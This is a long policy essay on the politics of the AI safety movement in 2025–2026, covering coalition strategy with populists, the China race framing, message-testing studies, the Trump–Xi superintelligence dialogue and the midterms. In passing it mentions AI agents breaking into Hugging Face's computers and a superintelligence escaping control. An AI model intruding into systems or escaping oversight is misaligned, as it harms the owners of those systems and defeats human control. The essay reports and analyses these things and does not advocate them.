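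Leicht wanted safety advocates to make a bargain with the tech right instead of joining the populists. Congress would override state AI laws, as the industry wished, and pass federal safety rules for the most capable models. *A Coalition For The Future* reports that almost everyone he spoke to at The Curve, an AI conference in California, would have accepted such a deal if they could have put it into law, but that many distrusted the other side. They had some reason to, because companies would be free of state laws as soon as the act passed, while the safety rules would depend on officials enforcing them year after year. Rawls would probably call the bargain a *modus vivendi*, and the industry would have less need of its partners once it had what it wanted.

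Events since then count somewhat against Leicht's preference. When Humans First and its allies asked Trump for compulsory testing, the populists wanted stronger safety measures than the government would accept. But they weren't governing, and Leicht's warning was about what populists would do in power.

### Whether safety groups should have other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a post on LessWrong, makes a different argument for discipline. In its example, an astronomer finds an asteroid with an even chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She warns Congress and raises money to deflect it, but between television appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder whether the asteroid is real. According to the post, prominent people in AI safety do the same thing when they argue online about housing, foreign wars and university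 life.

The post calls such arguments "hobby politics". It says that safety requires some politics, such as laws on computing power or treaties with rival states, but that any other politics annoys people who might have agreed about AI. It recommends that safety organisations take no position on other subjects and look for champions in both parties, and that their most visible staff keep their other opinions to themselves.

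The post draws its warning from climate change, which became a party issue in the United States even though it endangers everybody. It blames the industries that stood to lose money, which spent decades presenting climate policy as left-wing, and activists who made this easy by taking up many other left-wing causes. Better discipline among activists would have removed only the second cause. Industry money is already entering AI politics too. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, claims to have raised $140 million.

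One critic of the LessWrong post thought the safety community had been wrong to avoid the left, which already opposed AI. In his view, this had allowed people worried about safety to take jobs at the AI companies and help them race. The post's writer answered that many on the left think AI doesn't work and call it a scam, so they reject the premise of the misalignment argument, that AI will become extremely powerful. The critic replied that the left contains many opinions, and quoted two left-wing writers who had predicted that AI might kill everyone. Another reader thought both writers were using extinction as a figure of speech while complaining about culture.

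Another objection was that the post's picture of left and right was too American. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, divide about evenly over action on climate change, and AI might eventually divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. That would be bad for a coalition whose members include Bannon and scientists who want a treaty with China.

The hardest objection for the post to answer came from a reader who said that many people in AI safety don't see their other causes as separate, because they think the same failure of countries and companies to cooperate is behind all of these problems. For someone who believes this, reforming political institutions is part of the work on AI, so the rule against hobby politics doesn't help them decide what to leave out.

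None of this rules out a broad alliance, and the post itself calls for each side of politics to have its own reason to care about AI. A safety organisation could sign a statement with a pastor and a union leader without taking a position on marriage or wages. That would preserve fidelity inside the organisation, but the organisation couldn't control what its allies tell their followers.

### The case for a broad movement

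In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Most were men, and nearly all were white. Transformer cites the protest as an example of what happens when a movement talks mainly to itself. Surveys found that women are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work in AI safety. Many of the people AI already affects, such as graduates looking for work and women humiliated by fake sexual images, have no connection with AI safety.

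John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs campaigns about extinction risk, told Transformer that he cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants them to approach parents who worry about their children and towns that don't want a data centre. Alexander McCoy, then head of the left wing of Humans First, argued that a persuasive case would never outweigh the industry's money. He said safety advocates needed allies with power of their own, and that Congress would write laws about AI with or without such allies. Existential risk already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so on this view advocates have little to lose by sharing the agenda.

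McCoy called jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires concentrating power. This diagnosis makes a mixed coalition easier to explain to its members. Its weakness, like that of Gideon Futerman's, is that a change of owner could answer it.

Leicht told Transformer that he saw a large gap in understanding between people who follow AI closely and everyone else, that he distrusted attempts to explain extinction risk to the "lowest common denominator", and that he had no solution. Sherman had already argued in the comments on Leicht's essay that people had a right to discuss the greatest danger to their families, and that no mass movement had ever succeeded without simple messages. Leicht replied that he welcomed public engagement and objected only to organisations that set out to manufacture it.

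He worries that politicians treat protest as a sign of what many other voters think. If they learn that a funder has organised the protesters, they can dismiss them, and perhaps dismiss genuine public concern as well. He thought the moratorium on state AI laws was defeated partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. The attacks on Humans First over its origins and funding partly support his view, since they damaged the group, although its conservative half survived them.

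Violence is another risk. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction risk and posted in a PauseAI chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that a broader movement would have given angry people something political to do. That is possible, but such a movement would also contain more people its organisers couldn't control. Sherman himself lost a job at the Center for AI Safety after about two weeks, when recordings emerged of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

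Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published some months earlier, discussed the climate movement as a model for managing such differences. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, said climate groups could use very different tactics because they all wanted to slow and reverse global warming. She wondered whether groups concerned with AI could similarly agree on a single aim. PauseAI US has tried something like this by welcoming people with any concern about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism to work on AI safety, doubted this would work. He expected passionate people with a poor understanding of AI to overwhelm the others, citing the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

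Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, announced a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with the harms AI is already causing. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (February 2026), he wrote that the vast majority of people in AI safety supported broad protests in theory but had misgivings when they had to work with groups that didn't emphasise existential risk. He had tried to keep the two groups distinct by giving PauseAI UK its own sign-up page and its own demands, which were about slowing the development of the most advanced systems. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported about 300 people at the protest's peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

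Readers on LessWrong disputed his claim about what most people thought. One asked whether it was true and said that many, including himself, feared the kind of conflationary alliance Critch had described. Miller answered that he was going by conversations with quite a few people, so the claim is an impression that nobody has measured.

A longer reply argued that the main task was to get people to understand the situation. Besides the misalignment argument, they needed to grasp that the companies really are aiming at superintelligence and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to stop alone. The writer had found that even people at the AI companies tended to imagine a better chatbot when they heard this, and he thought talking about present harms would usually make the misunderstanding worse. He would have felt differently if a good, politically feasible policy had lacked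 only votes. But the policies he thought would help were drastic, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight specialised AI chips, or negotiating an international pause with China. He thought governments would adopt them only if the people involved had a nearly accurate picture of the danger.

It is reasonable to judge how broad a coalition should be by how much its policy would burden its own supporters. The heavier the burden, the more it matters that they accept the misalignment argument. Many people can support compulsory testing without thinking much about why, since it places no burden on most voters. A limit on private ownership of chips would annoy many people, and a supporter who cared mainly about jobs would have little reason to put up with it.

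Miller's partners had their own demand, that the government fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In these assemblies, a small number of citizens hear from experts before they decide. One reader expected a disaster, because much of the public has been wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Another replied that assembly members have time and pay to study the subject. If the misalignment argument is sound, the members might adopt it, so this demand from a present-harms group could also increase fidelity. If they rejected the argument, campaigners would have to accept the result, because the decision would bind the government.

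### What message tests have measured

A few researchers have tested whether messages about extinction persuade people better than messages about nearer problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children were the most effective at mobilising them. The researchers suggest that talk of extinction does badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily picture themselves in the story. The result supports Sherman's side roads as a way to get attention, but it doesn't show that someone who responds to a message about children will go on to support a ban on superintelligence.

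A larger study, with over 10,000 participants, had similar results, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Participants who saw different accounts of AI were more concerned about present dangers such as job loss, bias and disinformation than about future catastrophes, and warnings about catastrophe didn't distract them from the present ones. That should reassure groups like Pull the Plug, which might fear that talk of extinction would draw attention away from their own cause. Leicht worries instead that talk of jobs and children will distract from extinction.

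People do respond to the case about catastrophe. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation, 32 per cent of them "much more". Participants reported these changes themselves, and someone who has just read a warning may think "more concerned" is the expected answer. "Federal regulation" could also mean anything from labels on chatbots to a ban.

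In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tried combining the two kinds of message in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one story in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups. It starts with familiar problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moves to the Hugging Face incident and ends with possible catastrophes. The nearer concerns lead up to the incident that comes closest to the misalignment argument, and they don't have to replace it. But focus groups are small, and the story made a case for guardrails in general, so it isn't clear how many listeners would have supported a ban or which part of the story persuaded them.

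These results suggest that campaigners needn't write completely different arguments for each party. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, also found no association between people's political ideology and their support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. These findings are mildly encouraging for the LessWrong reader who wanted people to understand the situation, but less so for campaigners who rely on distrust of the companies. However, the survey asked only whether AI requires regulation, and a pattern across seven countries may hide a partisan divide in one of them.

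None of these tests measured whether the effect lasted or what supporters do when the reason that persuaded them goes away. Leicht and his critics most need evidence on the second question. A researcher could randomly assign people to hear either the misalignment argument or a message about jobs, then ask whether they support a ban on superintelligence. Some months later, she could tell half of each group that the government had guaranteed the incomes of displaced workers, and ask everyone again. If the people who had heard about jobs then abandoned the ban much more often than the others, Leicht's doubts would look justified. If both groups held firm, people's initial reason for joining would matter less than he supposes. She could also run the test with a trusted politician's endorsement of the companies in place of the income guarantee.

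## China as the reason to go ahead

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence can argue that if the United States stops, China will build it first, without having to show that it would be safe. This is the China framing, which presents AI policy mainly as a race the United States must not lose. The framing is a hard test for the alliance because an ally can change sides without forgiving the companies, by accepting their technology as a national weapon. Anyone who accepts the misalignment argument can't change sides this way, yet some of the people most worried about misalignment had used the China framing themselves.

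### American leadership as a way in

AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), described how it makes its case to Republicans in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published soon after Trump won the 2024 election. In its own survey that year, fewer than 2 per cent of alignment researchers and effective altruists described themselves as conservative, so it thought few others would try to reach Republicans. Its staff had spent months talking to members of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. They explained how little anyone knows about what goes on inside a model, then gave examples of weak security at the laboratories and of Chinese theft of American technology. Once officials understood this, they often proposed measures themselves, such as more money for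 the government's AI Safety Institute. Lawmakers also liked the idea of an alignment research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

This is the company's own account of its meetings, and it admitted that it did the same kind of neglected research it wanted the government to fund. It also misjudged Trump, or at least his view changed. It took his 2024 remarks about frightening "super duper AI" to mean that he probably sympathised with the basic concern, but two years later he was calling the danger a hoax.

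AE Studio kept more of the misalignment argument than groups usually do when they borrow a slogan. It told Republicans that an unaligned artificial general intelligence would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one, so a country that won the race by building such a system would gain nothing. It also promised that a conservative approach "doesn't require slowing progress". Both statements can be true only if making a system safe takes little time.

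### When safety costs time

Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe the alignment tax. AE Studio hoped for a negative tax, meaning techniques that make a system more capable by aligning it better. It expected the new government to refuse any significant positive tax.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. If making a superintelligence controllable takes four months, they can do the work and still finish first. If it takes two years, an official who supports alignment for the sake of American leadership has a reason to skip it, while someone who accepts the misalignment argument has a reason to wait. If alignment work made AI systems more competitive (a negative "alignment tax"), this conflict would not arise, but companies would then do the work for profit and would hardly need a political coalition to make them. The coalition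 matters most when safety work takes a lot of time or money, which is also when concern for American leadership favours going ahead without it.

How far a China hawk should go along with the researchers depends on what the researchers ask for. Suppose a voter values a superintelligence under American control at +1, one under Chinese control at −1 and a world in which nobody builds one at 0. She thinks the United States would win a race with probability 0.8, and that losing control of the winner's system would be as bad as a Chinese victory. If *p* is the probability that the winner loses control, racing is worth (1 − *p*) × (0.8 − 0.2) − *p*, or 0.6 − 1.6*p*. A treaty that both countries keep is worth 0, so she should prefer the treaty if *p* is above 0.375. If she thinks losing control would be ten times worse than a Chinese victory, because it might kill everybody, the threshold falls to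 about 0.06.

A halt by the United States alone scores much lower. If China is then certain to build superintelligence, the halt is worth −1 on her original values, whatever *p* is, and racing is better unless losing control is certain. She could therefore accept most of the misalignment argument and still refuse to stop alone. But the calculation assumes that China would continue even if the United States stopped, and that racing doesn't increase *p*.

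Readers of *Making a conservative case for alignment* disputed both assumptions. One compared the race to a game of chicken in which the drivers keep adding horsepower and turning later, so past success at steering is no guide to the next attempt. Another thought China had shown no interest in racing and that American hawks had imagined the contest. The second claim has become harder to defend since Lowenkron and Sullivan, in *Tech titans, Trump fete China's Xi Jinping at lavish state dinner*, reported in September 2026 that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap with American models. That doesn't prove Beijing would refuse a treaty, since a government can back its companies and also fear losing control of AI.

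The same readers disagreed about whether Republicans could ever sign a deal with China. One pointed out that Ronald Reagan had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and said a deal might be possible if it clearly served American interests and inspectors could verify it. Another replied that the Soviet Union was liberalising and close to collapse at the time. This reader thought each party was least willing to end an arms race with the country it feared most, which for Republicans was China.

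### What the populists have accepted

At the National Conservatism conference in 2025, Michael Toscano complained that beating China would cost families too much. This is one of the populist right's clearest rejections of the China argument. His objection doesn't depend on who would win, so warnings that China might win can hardly weaken it. However, it leaves open what he would want if China went ahead and the United States did not.

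The Institute for Family Studies' *How Trump Can Save the Future* (November 2025) described the movement to limit AI as "not pro-China, anti-innovation, or 'doomer'". The institute evidently expected opponents to accuse the movement of helping Beijing. By also rejecting "doomer", it distanced itself from the researchers who fear extinction.

Steve Bannon has gone further towards the hawks. *Bannon Urges Hard Decoupling From China, Calls It ‘Existential’ Threat* (Stepman, 2025) reported that at the same conference he demanded that the United States "hard decouple starting tomorrow morning". He called Beijing the greatest external threat to the country and everything else a sideshow. Seven weeks later he signed FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence. He already held both views when he joined, so the China framing didn't turn him away from an earlier position.

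A year later, Bannon explained how he fitted these views together in NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). He wants regulation, but not a halt to American AI development. He wants to "shut it down" in China by cutting off American technology, which he believes is possible "because we give them everything". The United States could then "take our time" and set up a regulator, perhaps on the model of the Atomic Energy Commission.

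Trump says the United States can't slow down because China would catch up. Bannon proposes to remove China as a competitor so that the United States can slow down, which is a better answer than ignoring the argument. If his plan worked, it would give researchers some of the time they want. But it depends on China being unable to manage without American technology, and Chinese companies have been catching up even though Washington already bars the export of Nvidia's best chips. His demand that American AI firms expel their Chinese employees could also backfire. NPR cites a Carnegie Endowment study of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working in the United States in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions years later. If they were expelled, many would presumably take what they know home.

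Bannon's model for a regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, oversaw the production of American nuclear weapons as well as regulating civilian reactors. A similar agency for AI could restrain the companies and also build superintelligence for the US government. If cutting China off failed, Bannon would have to choose between racing and a treaty with the Chinese government, which he regards as the main threat. He signed a text that prohibits superintelligence without mentioning China, but his interview suggests he would find it easier to race.

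Senator Josh Hawley has reasons for opposing the industry that have little to do with China. In his speech at the conference, summarized in his office's *ICYMI* (2025), he attacked transhumanism, the ambition to transcend human limits through technology, as a threat to the "common man". In June 2026, he described decisions about AI as questions of "labor and the family, of freedom and the value of human life", according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026).

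When Hawley talks about chips, though, he accepts the race with China. "If we want to beat China," he told The Daily Signal, the United States must limit China's use of American technology. He introduced a bill to ban trade with China in AI technology and American investment in Chinese AI development. The ban would slow China and leave American laboratories as free as before. Hawley has separately proposed restrictions on those laboratories, so he holds both positions, much as Bannon does. He would have to choose between them if a colleague offered to support the trade bill in return for dropping the restrictions.

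### Chips as a grievance against the companies

The industry wants to sell to China, and people who expected the China argument to win populists over to the industry overlooked this. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. But according to David Feith's testimony, published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for that market, in April 2025 and then allowed them in July. In December it also approved exports of the H200, which is weaker than Nvidia's newest chips but still highly capable.

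Bannon told The Daily Signal that the "broligarchs" were trying to persuade Washington that it could safely give the Chinese Communist Party "the entire ecosystem". For him, hostility to China is another reason to distrust the companies. The technology entrepreneur Tim Estes said the pro-family camp had allied with both the populists and the national security camp, which worries about Chinese influence. On chip exports, then, concern about China has kept some of Trump's supporters opposed to the industry.

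The grievance would disappear if the companies lost or gave up the Chinese market. A hawk who wanted only that would then have little reason to oppose an American superintelligence programme. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute already holds a similar view. He told The Daily Signal that technology companies should be accountable, but that the country must avoid over-regulating AI so that it doesn't lose to China.

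### Trump, Xi and the Super Intelligence Dialogue

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an AI slowdown and won support from several rivals. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported that Trump rejected the idea on 14 September 2026, warned of a fierce race with China and blamed the political backlash on a Chinese "conspiracy". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes his reasoning as "Whoever wins AI, wins."

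The conspiracy charge puts more pressure on allies than the race argument does. An ally can answer the race argument by proposing a treaty or a chip ban, but the conspiracy charge makes any call for caution look like helping the enemy. Trump's reply was also a better answer to a unilateral halt than to Amodei's proposal, which included negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China.

Ten days later Xi Jinping was in Washington. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*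 (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

In ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, explained the need for the channel: most governments have no AI department, so nobody knows whom to call when something goes wrong. He compared it to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin. It could be useful if one country's AI agents broke into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But it doesn't limit what either country builds, and a warning would help little once a superintelligence had escaped. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

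Few in the alliance got what they had asked for. Bernie Sanders wanted a negotiated pause, but the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump’s summitry* (2026) concluded that bipartisan calls for a meaningful AI framework had fallen "on deaf ears". Bannon wanted to cut China off, but Trump gave Xi a state dinner with the heads of the technology companies. Greer's statement that the talks had not included the most advanced chips, the "crown jewels", should have reassured the hawks a little.

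Republican criticism of the visit concerned other matters. *Xi's visit met with Republican criticism* (Talcott and Mueller, 2026) reports that Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, suggested in a speech that Trump should not be hosting Xi, and that four other senators wrote to Trump about Taiwan. Their criticism suggests how a treaty might fare, though it doesn't show what they think of AI talks. Ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 opponents could block it, and senators who object to hosting Xi are unlikely to welcome an agreement that relies on Chinese promises.

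The name may also matter. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Trump had told the United Nations that American government documents would do the same. If officials use the word for every AI product, a ban on superintelligence will sound like a ban on AI, and Trump can claim to be talking to China about superintelligence when the talks cover something much more ordinary.

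### What the public thinks about competing with China

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition with China highly, though the article doesn't give the size of the gap. Majorities of both parties wanted human control.

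If 80 per cent of adults rate human control highly and 45 per cent rate competition with China highly, at least 25 per cent must rate both highly. That is more than half of those who rate competition highly. The China framing is meant to move these voters, but the poll can't show which aim they would choose if the two conflicted, because it let people call every aim important.

A teacher in Utah told the pollsters' reporters that she didn't see why China's actions should stop Americans from being "more humane". Like Toscano, she rejects the race without claiming that nobody could win it. To find out how many others agree, a pollster could ask half of a sample about a ban on superintelligence and the other half about a ban that China might not observe. The gap between the two groups within each party would show how much that party's support depends on China stopping too.

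### A ban, export controls or a treaty

By late September 2026 the China argument had not brought Bannon, Hawley or Toscano over to the companies' side. Toscano rejects it as a sufficient reason. Bannon and Hawley accept that China is a rival the United States must beat, and use this against the companies that want to sell to it. Their resistance is modest evidence in the alliance's favour, since Trump had by then backed the opposite view and accused those who disagreed of disloyalty. Less encouragingly, Bannon, who signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, now says he doesn't want to halt American development. The two positions are compatible in principle, because companies can develop AI without aiming at superintelligence, but the leading laboratories are aiming at it, and a ban would halt their most important work.

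Export controls divide the allies least. The researchers can support them because they slow one competitor, and the populists because they hurt both Beijing and the companies' sales. Some researchers might worry that the controls would make China less willing to negotiate. The allies are already split over a treaty. Sanders, Max Tegmark of FLI and Geoffrey Miller all want an agreement with Beijing, and by the voter's arithmetic above, a fear of losing control supports that demand best. But Bannon treats China as a country to defeat, and most Republican senators would need a lot of persuading to support a treaty.

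Agreement on a domestic ban looks secure only until someone has to draft the law. Suppose a senator proposed suspending the ban whenever the president certified that China was building superintelligence. Hawks could vote for the amendment and still say they supported the ban. Anyone who accepts the misalignment argument would have to vote against it, because it would allow an American superintelligence just when both countries were racing to build one. Trump already says the United States is in such a race, so he could make the certification as soon as the law took effect.

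## A friendly president backs the companies, September to December 2026

In 2025 the LessWrong commenter dr_s predicted that if Donald Trump decided AI was good, a large share of the alliance's right-wing members would leave together. In September 2026 Trump went further, telling Americans that the danger was invented. Before the month ended he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, who promised to police themselves.

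The months that followed are the closest thing to a test of the prediction, but they test only part of it, because the trusted leader embraced the companies and the populists did not take them over. Someone who distrusted Sam Altman or Elon Musk in August was still being asked to trust the same men in October, though the president now vouched for them. The period therefore doesn't show what Steve Bannon's listeners would want if one of their own ran a laboratory. Trump had also supported the industry throughout his term, so anyone on the right who joined the alliance in 2025 had already disagreed with him about it. Disagreeing became politically riskier in September, because calling for caution now meant contradicting the president on a question of fact, and he accused people who did so of helping China. An election was also seven weeks away, which gave Republican candidates their own reason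 to avoid association with an unpopular industry.

### Trump dismisses the warnings

On 14 September Trump used his argument about China to reject Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. That week he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a "smart president", and NPR reported that he meant himself. According to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026), he called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and derided people who wanted to block data centres as "backwards and poor". When support grew for a global agreement on AI before Xi Jinping's visit, Trump said his government rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

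These remarks would affect allies differently. A nationalist who dislikes treaties might find "globalist" persuasive without thinking any better of the companies. Calling the danger a hoax contradicts the misalignment argument, so it is most likely to persuade people who had accepted the danger only on trust. The remark about a smart president would give his followers the easiest reason to drop their opposition, because they could still believe AI is dangerous but trust him to handle it. Many antiwar Democrats seem to have reasoned this way about Obama.

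Not all Republicans repeated the message. Trump's own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned candidates in a memo leaked that month that "unqualified support for building more AI data centres is a losing position". He also told them not to treat local people as ill-informed. In a poll for the Financial Times, 43 per cent of Americans had seen an advertisement about data centres on television or online. A Republican voter in September could easily have heard different messages from the president and the local candidate.

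Some conservatives who disliked Trump's position blamed his advisers, especially David Sacks, and his friendship with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. This explanation let them oppose the policy while staying loyal to Trump, which makes dissent easier and helps the alliance for now. But people who believe it might stop complaining once Trump changed his advisers, even if the companies went on building the same systems.

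### Sanders wants a law and Bannon an order

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke. The programme was as mixed as FLI's lists of signatures. The day before, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported that the speakers would include Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety; Senator Marsha Blackburn; Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and several union leaders.

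Curi's earlier interviews suggest what some of them would accept. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, pointed to an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft that protects students' data and gives teachers more information about the technology. The agreement may be good, but it also shows that a company can meet a union's concerns privately without changing its plans for more powerful systems.

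Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, said she would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in return for a bad AI law. Blackburn had briefly accepted a similar exchange in June 2025. Garcia's refusal suggests that someone with a single cause can be harder to win over with a concession than a politician with several. But her cause is children's safety, and she might not consider a law bad merely because it allowed superintelligence.

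Sanders wanted legislation, and Curi reported that he planned to introduce his bill to ban superintelligence the following week. He told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and accused Congress of having been asleep under both parties. Bannon called for Trump to take immediate executive action while Congress worked on longer-term laws. He told NPR, when discussing his difference with Trump, "This is one we're going to have to disagree on."

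The choice affects how each man has to treat the president. An executive order needs no votes in Congress, but only Trump can sign one, and the next president can revoke it in a day. Bannon's plan depends on Trump changing his mind, which gives Bannon a reason to stay on good terms with him. Sanders, who called the president's "ignorance" on AI "truly embarrassing", had less to lose because Trump was unlikely to sign his bill anyway. A ban passed by Congress would be harder to undo, but without Trump's signature it would need two-thirds of both chambers.

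Bannon was also suspicious when the companies asked for rules. He told NPR that regulation could give the largest laboratories a "moat" against competitors and let them shift financial risk onto the public. Distrust of the companies can therefore lead an ally to oppose a safety law as well as support one. If Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the same bill as the researchers, Bannon would have a reason to oppose it.

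The Irish Times wrote that Bannon had joined Sanders in demanding a pause. That probably overstates his demand, since NPR had interviewed him and reported that he didn't want American development to halt.

### The accord, Musk's return and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the wording quoted by Blaze Media, they agreed that they "should implement" four layers of control: internal safety controls, an internal team to check that these work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. CBS News reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

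The audits are meant to check that AI models act as intended, which is closer to the misalignment argument than the letter Humans First sent Trump in May. But an auditor can confirm that a company follows its procedures without learning what goals a trained system has. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that failed an audit could continue as before.

If the danger were a hoax, the companies would have little need for four layers of control against it, but this contradiction may not trouble Trump's followers much. Some can conclude that there is no danger and others that the president has dealt with it, which would give both groups a reason to stop campaigning.

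Musk returned to government work at the start of October to lead a 120-day Pentagon study of the future of war with Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the defence company Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk is back in Trump's government* (2026). He had previously run the Department of Government Efficiency and overseen deep cuts to the federal workforce (Kitson, *Elon Musk returns to Trump administration as co-lead on Pentagon war study*, 2026). Less than three weeks before his return, he had supported Amodei's call to slow down. The appointment brought the owner of an AI laboratory into government, when the populists' complaint was that such men already had too much influence there. It is therefore poor evidence on whether the populists would accept a laboratory whose owner they liked.

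On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders he named were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to be a managing partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force is to consult religious organisations, consumers, public interest groups and industry, so critics of the companies may get a hearing from officials whose first task is to win the AI race. CBS News' account of the announcement does not mention any power to delay or stop a model.

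### The Republican defeat and a new chief of staff

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 19 November Democrats had flipped 44 House seats and nine Senate seats and were due to hold 56 seats in the new Senate, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News. Technology donors had given Republican campaign groups more than $600 million, according to a Financial Times report carried in Arabic by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Musk alone spent over $400 million, about half of it supporting Ken Paxton, the party's losing Senate nominee in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk backs away from Trump’s MAGA brand* (2026).

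It is tempting to conclude that voters punished the party for its friendship with the AI industry. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, Annie Andrews beat Senator Darline Graham with advertisements that called her "Data Center Darline". Several communities also voted to restrict data centres, according to Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*

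The statistical evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. That figure means little without knowing how many Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts were also boosters. If 80 per cent of the Republicans in close races were boosters, 13 of 15 would be unremarkable, since one would expect about 12.

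Blaze Media's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) also offers direct evidence against the idea. It cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which AI and data centres ranked 19th among voters' issues. In exit polls, almost 40 per cent named the economy as their main concern and nearly a third named the state of democracy. The column relies on Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat and former Google employee who has an interest in this conclusion because he founded a technology lobby group. Still, the ranking fits earlier findings that people worry about AI without putting it first. Data centres may have mattered mostly through electricity bills, which voters would probably count as part of the economy.

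What Republican politicians believe about the defeat may matter more to the alliance than its true cause. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that the party should send the technology executives back to Silicon Valley. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, said that Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters. Their reading is unsurprising, since both had opposed the companies before the election. But the result gave them an electoral argument to use on colleagues who had never cared about superintelligence.

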